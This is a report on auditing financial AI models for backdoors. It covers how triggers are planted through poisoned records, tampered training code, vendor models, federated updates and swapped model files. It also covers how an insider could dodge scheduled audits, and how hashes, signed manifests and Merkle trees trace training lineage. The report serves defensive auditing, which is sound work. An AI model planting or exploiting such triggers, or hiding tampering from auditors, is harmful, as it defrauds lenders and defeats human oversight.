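# Auditing Financial AI for Backdoors: Model Decisions and Training-Data Lineage

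## What a backdoor in a financial model is

Banks, insurers and investment firms use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, which payments to hold for a fraud check and which securities to buy. These models learn their decision rules from past records, and nobody writes those rules down. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has planted in the model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

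*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen to a bank. To automate loan approval, the bank hires an outside consultancy to build a model that predicts default. The bank tests the model rigorously on representative past data, and the model does well. But the consultancy has planted a backdoor, so a slight change to any customer's profile, such as the salary or address, secures approval even if a model without the backdoor would have rejected the application. The consultancy can then sell "guaranteed approval" and tell each buyer which harmless-looking details to adjust.

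Kalavasis and colleagues split the scheme into two procedures. The planting procedure takes an honest model and returns an altered one together with a key, which works like a password. The activating procedure takes an application, the key and a desired answer, and returns a nearly identical application that gets that answer. In their simplest version, the password sits in the least significant bits of the input. The altered model checks those bits and gives the desired answer if the password is there. Otherwise, it returns the honest model's answer. The weaknesses for the attacker are that anyone who reads the model's code can see the check, and anyone who learns the password can reuse it on any application. The rest of their paper removes both weaknesses under cryptographic assumptions, so some backdoors can escape detection even by an inspector who has the whole model.

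### Terms and measures

*CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that work on tables of data, gives the usual formal statement. Write $F_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets), $T$ for the operation that stamps the trigger onto an input $x$, and $y_t$ for the attacker's chosen output. The attacker wants

$$F_\theta(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every } x,$$

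and also wants the altered model to agree with an honest one on nearly all inputs without the trigger, since a visible loss of accuracy would prompt questions.

Suppose a lender trained its loan model on 200,000 past loans and now uses it to assess 10,000 applications a month. Before training, an attacker gained access to 1,000 of the records, all for loans that had defaulted. The attacker relabelled each loan as repaid and wrote the same combination of values into its record: a stated monthly income ending in 37, home repairs as the purpose, and a term of 42 months. That combination is the trigger, and the 1,000 altered records are called poisoned records. The model learned from them to predict that applicants with the trigger will repay. The trigger appears in 20 applications each month.

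The *poisoning rate* is the share of training records that the attacker added or altered, here 1,000 in 200,000, or 0.5%. (*CatBack* divides by the number of clean records instead, which gives almost the same figure at rates this low.) The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. If the lender's model approves 19 of the month's 20 applications with the trigger, the rate is 95%. This somewhat overstates the damage, because a few of these applicants may have been creditworthy anyway. If a model without the backdoor would have approved six of the 19, the backdoor changed 13 decisions. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Researchers report attack success rate and clean accuracy together because an attacker needs both to be high. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), for example,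 reports both for each combination of model, dataset and poisoning rate.

An ordinary accuracy test mainly measures clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the lender scores its model on 10,000 loans with known outcomes, and the model gets 20 of them wrong because they carry the trigger. Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that is 90% accurate, the standard error on a sample of that size is about 0.3 points, so the lender couldn't distinguish the drop from sampling error. If nobody has used the trigger yet, the test loans don't contain it and accuracy doesn't fall at all. If the lender drew its test loans from the same altered table, one in 200 would be a poisoned record with a false label. The backdoored model would match those false labels and score up to half a point higher than a model without the backdoor.

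Experiments on insurance data fit this arithmetic. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, a team of six with four members from the German insurer Debeka, trained models to predict health-insurance claims from a public dataset, using about 11,100 training records. They then added up to 30 crafted records to the training set. When these were copies of a single record, the models' overall error showed no trend, yet one copy halved the predicted claim for that record. Memorising one record does not give a model a working trigger, because a trigger must also work on other people's records. Here the results were mixed across two datasets, with the attacks working well on the models trained on one and poorly on the models trained on the other.

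### Evasion, poisoning, drift and honest error

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 subtypes, from flipped labels to deepfakes that defeat identity checks. Only two involve planted triggers, so an auditor who finds a model giving wrong answers has several other explanations to rule out.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unaltered and looks for a small change to the input that moves it across the model's decision threshold. Zeng and colleagues note that in fraud detection this may mean adjusting an amount, a merchant code or a timestamp while keeping the transaction plausible. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes evasion from backdoors by timing, since attackers create these "adversarial examples" at test time and insert backdoors at training time. The distinction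 matters in an audit because evasion leaves no trace in a model's lineage, the record of where its training data came from, who changed the data and how, and which model the data trained. However, *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses the term "Backdoor-as-a-Service" for an attack that exploits biases already latent in an unaltered model, using only its ordinary query interface. The paper acknowledges that the attack implants nothing in the conventional sense, and under the 2021 distinction it is evasion.

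Data poisoning is the wider practice of corrupting training data, and much of it involves no trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels at random cut a fraud model's recall (the share of frauds it catches) from 88% to 47%. A routine test on clean data would reveal that drop. Poisoning can also make a model misjudge one specific applicant without creating a pattern that others could reuse. Kühlem and colleagues point out that the distinction between backdoors and other poisoning is less clear in tabular data, because a trigger there has to consist of ordinary field values. One of their patterns was an accountant with heart disease living in York, which describes a target group about as much as a trigger.

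Drift can happen without an attacker, as when defaults rise in one industry but the model keeps judging by the old pattern. Its errors then spread over many kinds of applicant. An honest mistake can look much more like a backdoor. If one branch filed its defaults late for a year, so that all its loans appear as repaid, the model will learn to favour that branch, and an outside observer will see a pattern that secures approval. The data and the decisions may look the same as after an attack, so auditors can tell the two apart only from the history of the change, meaning who made it and why.

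### How a backdoor gets in

*CatBack* lists three technical methods for planting a backdoor: poisoning the data, tampering with the training code, and altering the parameters after training. Financial firms also buy finished models, retrain models on a schedule and sometimes train them jointly with competitors, and each practice gives an attacker another opportunity. Anyone who uses the backdoor leaves entries in the decision log, which stores the inputs, model version, output and any human override for each decision. The invented lender's log would record 240 triggered applications a year. Until the backdoor is first used, the log holds no trace of it, so an auditor can examine only the data, the code and the model.

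Altering records or labels probably takes the least access. Kühlem and colleagues consider a malicious broker who feeds crafted cases to an insurer, or an attacker who compromises one of the insurer's many local branches. One branch may be enough, because a few records can suffice. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which covers models that spot network intrusions, describes attacks through outside suppliers. An attacker can upload a poisoned dataset to a public host such as Kaggle, set up a spoofed copy of a genuine dataset, or bribe a firm that labels data. A bank that buys labelled fraud cases runs the same risk.

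The attacker's task is harder than the small numbers suggest. Routine removal of duplicate records would wipe out a batch of identical poisoned ones, and a trigger built on a rare value, such as a small city, stops working if the modelling team drops that value from its inputs. The trigger is also hard to choose. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* uses values outside the natural range so that no ordinary record sets off the backdoor by accident. But a clerk would notice an applicant aged 200, and lying about age on an insurance form may void the contract. The attacker therefore has to know in advance roughly who will use the backdoor, and build the trigger from values those people can truthfully or safely state.

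This route also leaves the most evidence in the data. The poisoned records are in the training table, share a set of values and a label, and may contradict the system they came from. At the invented lender, the payment history still shows 1,000 defaults that the training table records as repaid.

An attacker can tamper with the training code and leave the stored data unchanged. The altered code applies the trigger to some records as it loads them for training. At the lender, a few added lines could stamp the trigger onto one loan in 200 and flip its label in memory, and a search of the stored table would find nothing. Evidence of the tampering is in the code's change history and in its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. An auditor can also retrain on the same data with clean code, which should produce a model that treats triggered applications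 differently from the original.

A buyer of a vendor's finished model can see neither the data nor the code used to train it. The bank with the dishonest consultancy is in this position. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) illustrates the risk with a fraud check. A new account starts several high-value transfers to recipients it has never paid before, and the model flags the case for fraud review with a score of 0.87. With the letters "cf" in front of the same description, the case skips review. The attacker controls the released model's training, and can keep the backdoor from firing on other tasks by adding correctly labelled examples from those tasks that contain the trigger. The fraud check is only an illustration; the paper's own tests used support routing, subscription cancellation and issue severity. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many firms may adapt the same upstream model, so one compromised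 original could pass its backdoor to all of them. The buyer can examine the model file, its behaviour under test and its decisions, but depends on the vendor for any information about the training data.

Each retraining reopens all of these routes. A lender that refits its model each quarter on recent loans gives an attacker four chances a year, and the attacker can spread the attack over several of them. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment on artificial two-dimensional data in which an attacker slipped a few malicious records into each round of updating. The error rate was zero after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. The attack moved the model's general decision boundary and used no trigger, so it is stronger evidence that slow poisoning can pass for drift than it is evidence about backdoors. Such an attack leaves traces in the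 individual batches and in the differences between successive versions' scores on a fixed set of applications. Comparing each version only with the one before it would have missed the poisoning in most of the first ten rounds.

In federated training, several banks build a shared model without pooling their customers' data. Each bank computes a change to the parameters from its own records and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes. Privacy rules forbid the server to look at the records, so a dishonest participant can send a change that passes the server's statistical checks but contains a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues describe a participant that could give certain laundering transactions "safe passage" through a joint detection model. The attacker may not need the labels. In one experiment they cite, which used LendingClub loan data among other datasets, a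 participant without access to the repayment outcomes achieved an attack success rate above 90%. The honest banks will find no poisoned records in their own tables. The evidence is in the submitted changes, if the server kept them, and in the shared model, where the backdoor can remain after the participant who planted it has left.

Someone with write access to the production system can add a backdoor without interfering with training, either by replacing the approved model file or by editing its parameters in place. Examining the training data and code won't reveal the change, because neither was altered. However, the hash of the running file will no longer match that of the approved one, and the system's access logs may show who made the change. Rerunning a past application through the approved file may also produce a different decision from the one logged.

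### Known cases

A search of public sources up to October 2026 found no confirmed backdoor in a production credit, fraud or trading model. The nearest case is an insider's alleged secret tampering, described in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Jian Wu, a developer at the investment firm Two Sigma, made unauthorised changes to at least 14 models that the firm used to forecast securities prices. The changes allegedly made the models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while Wu presented them as original, which raised his pay. The SEC says they also caused at least $165 million of harm to certain clients, which the firm repaid. Criminal charges, which are also allegations, followed on the same day as the SEC's. *Quant At Investment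 Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, described Wu as a fugitive.

On these allegations, Wu did not plant a backdoor, because the altered models needed no trigger. But by the SEC's dates, Wu could change live models without approval for about 21 months, and that access would have been enough to install one. According to AML Intelligence (2025), employees noticed in 2023 that the forecasts of Wu's models correlated more closely than expected with those of other models. This was visible because the changes affected the forecasts in general. A backdoor that affects only 20 applications in 10,000 would leave a much weaker sign in the outputs.

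We can't infer much about how common backdoors are from the lack of confirmed cases, because ordinary tests miss them and a firm that found one would have few reasons to publish it. Without confirmed cases, the measured success rates of both attacks and detection methods come from experiments. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have validated many defences only on simplified benchmarks, and that proprietary data limits how far anyone can reproduce results from real deployments. They rate trigger-based attacks as a very high risk to the financial system, but they base that rating partly on experiments with photographs of faces and everyday objects, and rely on argument to extend those results to finance.

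## Deciding which models to audit, how often and with what access

Searching a model for backdoors is slow, specialised work, and a firm that runs dozens of models can't search all of them every month. It has to decide which models to audit first, what the auditors may see and when to repeat the audits.

### Ranking the models

US supervisors want banks to give the closest oversight to their most material models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines materiality by a model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and by its purpose. This definition reflects what the bank could lose if the model is wrong in general, but an attacker cares about how much one chosen answer is worth and how many times they can get it before anyone notices.

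The two rankings can differ a lot. At the invented lender, the backdoor changes 13 decisions a month. If the average loan is $15,000 and none of those 13 borrowers repays anything, the people using the backdoor gain $195,000 a month. Suppose the lender also has a model that selects outgoing transfers for a fraud check. A single $200,000 transfer that skips the check is worth more to an attacker than a month of bad loans, and it leaves one triggered entry in the decision log instead of 20. The fraud model may therefore be the one to audit first, even if it affects only a small part of the lender's business.

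It also matters whether the lender can undo the decision. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that examiners may consider, along with the system's autonomy and whether it came from a third party. The law firm's examples of higher-consequence uses include systems that release fraud holds. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, and leaves models like the lender's under SR 26-2 (OCC, 2026), but these factors are suitable for ranking either kind of model for backdoor audits.

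A valuable model is more likely to be attacked if many people can alter it. Suppose 40 branches file the lender's loan records, six engineers can edit the training table and three administrators can replace the live model file. That makes at least 49 possible sources of tampering, before counting stolen accounts. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, from an open-source group in the finance industry, warns that attackers with stolen developer credentials can tamper with build and deployment systems much as an insider could. The lender can't list everyone who could alter a vendor's model. The ranking should also cover shared data. If the lender trains its approval, pricing and credit-limit models on the same loan table, the 1,000 poisoned records could affect all three, so the table needs its own audit.

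Frequent retraining gives attackers more chances to poison a model. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting poisoned records into any one retraining, independently of the others, the chance over a year is about 4% with quarterly retraining and 11% with monthly retraining. For an insider with standing access to the table, the chances aren't independent, so the length of that access matters more than the number of retrainings.

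Multiplying these factors makes more sense than adding them. A model that predicts which reminder letter a late payer will answer might retrain weekly on data that 20 people can edit, but a backdoor in it would be worth almost nothing to an attacker.

The ranking misses any model that isn't on the firm's list. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* points out that a vendor may add AI to a product in a routine update, so a firm may be using AI in a process without knowing it. SR 26-2 also excludes rule-based software from its definition of a model, so a bank that builds its list from that definition could leave out the rules that turn a credit score into an approval. Someone could hide an approval in those rules with one line of code.

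### What each level of access allows

Auditors with black-box access can only query a model, while those with white-box access can also inspect its parameters. Decision logs, training data and the training pipeline each provide information that auditors can't get from either kind of access.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send made-up applications, change a few fields at a time and watch for refusals that turn into approvals | Whether some combination they didn't try is a trigger |
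| Decision logs | Look for unusual patterns among real approvals, and compare them with later defaults and human overrides | Whether the model contains a backdoor that nobody has used yet |
| Parameters (white-box) | Search for triggers by calculation, study how the model processes an input, and compare the file's hash with the approved one | How a suspicious rule got into the model, and whether it was deliberate |
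| Training data | Search for groups of records that share values and a label, and check them against the source systems | Whether someone tampered with the training code or edited the model afterwards |
| Full training pipeline | Rerun the training from the recorded data and code, and compare the result with the live model | Whether the source records were false before they entered the pipeline |

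A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. A bank that buys its fraud model has its own decision log but may never see the parameters, while an outside consultant might receive the model file but no customer records.

Auditors who can only query a model can miss a backdoor. Suppose the lender's form offers 12 loan purposes and terms from 1 to 60 months. With 100 possible endings for the stated income, those three fields allow 72,000 combinations, and one of them is the trigger. Auditors with their own copy of the model could try every combination in an afternoon if they knew which fields to vary, but they don't, and a form with 20 fields offers 1,140 ways to choose three. A vendor that charges for each query or limits the rate could make even a partial search impractical. A system that returns a score is easier to audit than one that returns only "approved" or "refused",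 because the score may change when a test application contains only part of the trigger.

Vendors often decide how much a bank can see. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, yet counts understanding the model's development data as sound practice. The bank has its best chance of securing access before it signs the contract. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* reports the law firm Polsinelli's advice to consider terms that provide for audit rights, notice of material changes and cooperation with investigations. US agencies may become more lenient about limited access. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) describes a draft under which a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk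 management guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the draft's comment period in November 2026.

Auditors also need to collect evidence by a route that a possible attacker doesn't control. If the model's developer exports the file for the audit, they can substitute a clean copy, so the auditors should copy the running file themselves. SR 26-2 calls for reviewers independent enough to stay objective, but also states that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on how the bank organises its risk function. That seems reasonable for honest errors, which a careful colleague can find, but it is much less reassuring when the colleague may have planted the backdoor.

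### Calendar audits and audits after a change

A calendar audit happens at fixed intervals. An event audit follows a change that could have let a backdoor in, such as a retraining, a vendor update or the departure of someone who had write access.

Retraining is the easiest of these to handle, because the firm controls the date and can hold back the new model until the audit is finished. A vendor update is harder, since the firm may not hear about it. When a developer leaves, the firm can revoke their access, but they still know any trigger they planted, and the backdoor still works. An audit at that point can focus on the records, code and files the developer changed.

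Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives one official argument for event audits. The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates or third-party modifications change its behaviour. The argument applies equally to a vendor's fraud model that contains no generative AI.

However, nobody can schedule an event audit for a change they don't know about, such as those Jian Wu allegedly made at Two Sigma over about 21 months. An annual schedule would have included at least one audit in that period, and a quarterly schedule would have included seven. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* combine the two approaches, calling for independent assessments at least once a year and for audit policies that also cover retraining, automated model updates and third-party machine-learning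 libraries.

### How long a backdoor survives

A short calculation shows what a shorter interval buys. Let $T$ be the number of months between audits, and let $p$ be the chance that any one audit finds a backdoor that is present. Suppose the attacker plants it at a random moment between two audits. The wait until the next audit is then $T/2$ on average. If each audit succeeds or fails independently of the others, it takes $1/p$ audits on average to find the backdoor, and every audit after the first adds another $T$ months. The mean exposure is therefore

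$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If each audit has a probability $p = 0.3$ of detecting the backdoor, a figure chosen only for illustration, the mean exposure is 8.5 months with quarterly audits and 34 months with annual ones. At 13 changed decisions a month, the lender would wrongly approve about 110 loans with quarterly audits and 440 with annual ones.

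Improving the test so that $p$ doubles to 0.6 cuts the mean for quarterly audits from 8.5 months to 3.5, while doubling the number of audits cuts it only to 4.25. If the attacker plants the backdoor during a quarterly retraining and the lender audits each new model before release, the initial wait of $T/2$ disappears and the mean falls from 8.5 months to 7.

The formula overstates the benefit of repeating an audit because it assumes that each audit has an independent 30% chance of success. If auditors run the same test on an unchanged model, they get the same answer. In that case, $p = 0.3$ means that the test finds 30% of backdoors and misses the other 70%, however often auditors repeat it.

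Suppose the lender retires the model three years after the attacker plants the backdoor, so that exposure can't exceed 36 months. With independent audits, the mean exposure is 8.4 months if audits are quarterly and 22.3 months if they are annual. If every audit repeats the same test on the same model, the means are 25.7 and 27.0 months. Quadrupling the number of audits then shortens the mean exposure by about six weeks, and only by finding the detectable backdoors sooner.

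Real audits probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose half of all backdoors are easy to find, with $p = 0.5$ at each audit, and half are hard, with $p = 0.1$. The average chance is still 0.3, but the mean exposure under quarterly audits is 16.5 months, nearly double the 8.5 that the formula gives for $p = 0.3$. The hard backdoors stay hidden for so long that they account for most of the mean.

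An audit is worth repeating mainly when something has changed since the last one. The auditors might use a different test or obtain a further level of access. The decision log also grows, at the lender by 60 triggered applications each quarter. Retraining changes the model, but if the poisoned records are still in the training data, the new version may learn the same backdoor and pass the same test.

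### What the rules ask

SR 26-2, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on April 17, 2026, sets no audit interval. It replaces SR 11-7, which had been in force since 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The timing and frequency of validation may vary with a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model before validation, with controls such as limits on its use. A backdoored model could therefore go into use before anyone has examined it.

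SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the lender's loan model. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though supervisors can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. It does not discuss deliberate tampering. Its checks cover whether a model performs as expected and whether its data are of good quality, and a loan model with a rare trigger can pass both. Supervisors do know about the threat, since an OCC report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) lists data poisoning among the challenges of more advanced AI.

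In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the OCC said that a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". Searches of news coverage up to late November 2026 did not find it. The FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology, which is described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The OCC and the Federal Reserve have also begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

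The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, is far more detailed. It contains 230 control objectives, and adopting them is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), the number that apply grows with a firm's use of AI, from 21 at the lowest of four stages to all 230 at the highest. The invented lender built its own model and lets it decide on loans, so it would probably fall in the highest stage. For each objective, the framework gives five example controls and four examples of evidence. KPMG also lists SR 11-7 among the framework's reference documents, though SR 11-7 was out of date within two months of the framework's release.

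Many of the objectives concern provenance. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they cover tracking data lineage, documenting training data, keeping records that let an auditor trace a decision, and audit rights over vendors. The sample in Illinois Lawyer Now includes Govern 1.1.3 (audits of legal compliance), Govern 6.1.1 (security criteria for choosing third-party AI) and Manage 3.1.5 (monitoring third-party risks and contracts). Neither account mentions poisoning. The U.S. Department of the Treasury had already warned in *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* that data poisoning can occur at any stage of development and the supply chain. Judging by these accounts, a lender that adopted the objectives would collect much of the evidence a backdoor audit needs but might never search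 it for a backdoor.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act (2024) requires sound management of training data, including its origin and preparation (Article 10), and automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime (Article 12). Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. None of the three articles sets an audit interval. The Act treats systems that score individuals' credit as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. A European version of the lender would therefore have to meet these requirements for its loan model but not for its fraud model, even though the fraud model may be the better target. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for credit scoring to December 2, 2027, the earlier of two new dates for high-risk systems that The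 National Law Review reported that month.

In its 2023 model-risk principles, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to sort models into tiers and use the tier to decide how often to revalidate each one. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in late 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk, and KPMG lists the authority's guidelines among the sources for the US framework. More recently, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption. Such plans would help after an attack but would not uncover a quiet backdoor.

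### Proportionate or fixed audits

The US agencies have chosen to match audit effort to risk. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The agencies make a similar case in their proposal on third parties. The Paypers reports that the agencies found some banks had read the earlier guidance as prescriptive and applied heightened oversight to every vendor, regardless of risk.

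The exposure formula allows a rough test of this case. Suppose the lender has 12 models and can run 12 audits a year. If it audits each model annually, a backdoor in any of them lasts 34 months on average, again with $p = 0.3$ and independent audits. If it instead audits the top two models quarterly and spreads the remaining four audits over the other ten, each of those ten is audited every 30 months. The mean exposure is then 8.5 months for the top two and 85 months for the rest. If the top two carry 90% of the risk, the risk-weighted average is about 16 months, less than half the 34 months under annual audits. The proportionate schedule gives a lower average than annual audits as long as the top two carry more than two-thirds of the risk.

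That condition is hard to meet when an attacker can choose which model to target. An insider who knows that a model is audited only every 30 months has a reason to pick that one, so the ranking becomes less accurate once the firm acts on it. Fixed audits remove this incentive. They also protect the audit from internal pressure, since a manager who wants to release a model quickly can dispute its risk tier but not a set date. Because the guidance is unenforceable, a bank that ranks its models badly may hear no objection until something goes wrong. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

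But a fixed date also helps an insider who can replace the live model file. They can restore the approved version the day before the audit and put the backdoored one back the day after. Unannounced audits make this much riskier, but they slightly lengthen the mean exposure. If audits come at completely random times, averaging one a quarter, the mean exposure is $T/p$, or 10 months instead of 8.5. The lender could keep the quarterly audits of its top two models, make them unannounced, and choose the models for the other four audits each year by lot from the remaining ten. An attacker inside the firm could then not count on any model going unaudited for the next 30 months.

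## Tracing the training data and confirming which model it produced

A lineage audit starts with the deployed model and works back to the records it was trained on. Auditors check whether anyone tampered with those records and whether training on them produced the deployed model. The second check is needed because clean records offer no protection if the deployed model came from somewhere else.

### The running model and its manifest

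The auditors first copy the model file from the production server and compute its hash. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single number gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the lender runs the model on four servers, the auditors hash all four copies, because an attacker who replaced only one would still get the chosen answer about a quarter of the time. The auditors also hash the code that prepares applications for the model and the file that holds the approval threshold, since a change to either could have the same effect as a change to the model.

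The hash only identifies the file. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), which describes a prototype for tying a deployed model to a verified file, acknowledges that such a check doesn't capture which datasets and processing steps shaped the model's behaviour. To trace those, the auditors need the manifest, the signed list of the exact data, code, settings and model files in a training run, with a hash for each. They search the lender's manifests for the hash they have just computed. If none contains it, someone has put a model into production outside the recorded process, which is itself an audit finding.

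*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a fairly complete set of contents for language models, and a loan model needs the same ones:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts and the exact version of the code
- the software environment, including library versions
- the settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and random seeds
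- the type of processor and its drivers
- the start and end times, with hashes of the training log and the finished model

The seeds and library versions look like minor details, but the auditors can't repeat the training without them.

Many lenders won't have all of this. In a 2026 survey of banking leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, only 18% were fully confident that they could pass an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days. Auditors can rebuild part of a missing manifest from backups, job logs and the code repository, but hashing the training table today doesn't show what it contained on the day of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions using a model to infer missing lineage, but warns that the model may hallucinate or confirm what the investigator already believes.

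A manifest is also useless as evidence if the attacker can rewrite it. Someone who alters the training table can compute its new hash and put that in the manifest, and the hashes will match. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. The auditors should get the public key from a separate, trusted source, because an attacker who could replace both the manifest and the public key could sign the forgery with their own key.

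The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the private key. If the developer who trained the model also signs the manifest, they can sign a false one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that separates the two roles. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a training platform, and gets back the trained model with a signed AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into it. A verifier can check the signature and compare the stored files with the hashes the platform recorded during training.

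SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, makes a similar distinction in its levels. At level 1 a record of the build exists, at level 2 the build service signs the record, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key away from the code that users ask it to run. At a lender that met level 3 for its training runs, none of the six engineers who can edit the training table could sign a manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project lets a publisher sign a list of hashes for all the finished model's files, so a bank that downloads the model can check that it received the same files. If the publisher planted a backdoor before signing, the signature will still be valid.

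One hash for the whole training table would show that something had changed, but not where. A Merkle tree can narrow down the location of the change. Suppose the lender keeps the table as four files. It hashes each file, hashes those results in pairs, then hashes the two pair hashes together to get the root. The table below shows what happens if someone changes one label in file 3. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

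| Item | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| File 2 | 04b9 | 04b9 |
| File 3 | e2f0 | 3b71 |
| File 4 | 91ad | 91ad |
| Files 1 and 2 | 5d33 | 5d33 |
| Files 3 and 4 | a806 | f2c4 |
| Root | c94f | 18de |

The manifest needs to include only the root. If the root has changed, auditors can follow the changed hashes down to file 3, provided the lender stored the original hashes. An auditor who has only file 3 can also confirm that it belongs to the signed table. To recompute the root, they need only two more hashes, the hash of file 4 and the combined hash of files 1 and 2. If the lender instead hashed each of its 200,000 records separately, an outside auditor could check any one record with 18 more hashes, without seeing another customer's data.

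### Sources and transformations

The auditors use the manifest to trace the training table back to its sources. Suppose the lender's ledger holds 212,000 loans. One job removes 7,000 loans that are too recent to have an outcome, and another removes 5,000 duplicates and incomplete records. A third adds credit-bureau data to the remaining 200,000, and a fourth labels each loan as repaid or defaulted. For each job, the auditors list the input, output, code version, row count and hashes.

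They then check that each job's input has the same hash as the previous job's output. A mismatch means the data changed between the two jobs. This works only if the lender computed the hashes when the jobs ran. Suppose the labelling job finished on Monday, the attacker altered 1,000 records on Tuesday, and the lender first hashed the table on Wednesday. Later audits will find a matching hash, but that shows only that the data hasn't changed since Wednesday. LSRI recommends committing dataset hashes to an append-only log before training starts. That would stop anyone from revising the hashes later, but it wouldn't reveal Tuesday's change, because the logged hash would be of the altered table.

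The auditors can also rerun the four jobs. Data preparation usually gives exactly the same result each time if the lender kept a copy of the ledger from the right date and sorts the rows the same way before hashing. If the rerun gives a different table, the recorded jobs can't account for all the changes.

Two open standards help with this tracing. W3C PROV describes lineage in terms of entities (such as a table), activities (such as a cleaning job) and agents (the people or systems responsible). OpenLineage defines a common format for data tools to report each job as it runs, including its inputs and outputs. A lender can use OpenLineage to assemble the list of jobs automatically, but if an attacker edits the table by hand, there may be no job to report.

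Banks also have older rules about tracing data. In BCBS 239, its 2013 principles on risk data, the Basel Committee asks banks to reconcile their risk data with its sources, including accounting data where appropriate. The principles are meant to ensure accurate risk reports at the largest international banks, but a bank that follows them should already have much of what a lineage audit needs. *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, summarises 42 interviews that the US Treasury held with financial firms and others in the sector. Some institutions were inventorying their data supply chain, covering provenance, lineage and transformations, usually under a chief data officer or similar lead.

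The Treasury has since supported a "data nutrition label" for the sector, one of six AI resources released in 2026. Grant Thornton describes it as a structured way to evaluate the quality of the data behind AI systems. Such a label could quickly give auditors a list of sources to trace, but poisoned data can still score well on quality. At the invented lender, for example, the 1,000 altered records have no missing fields or impossible values.

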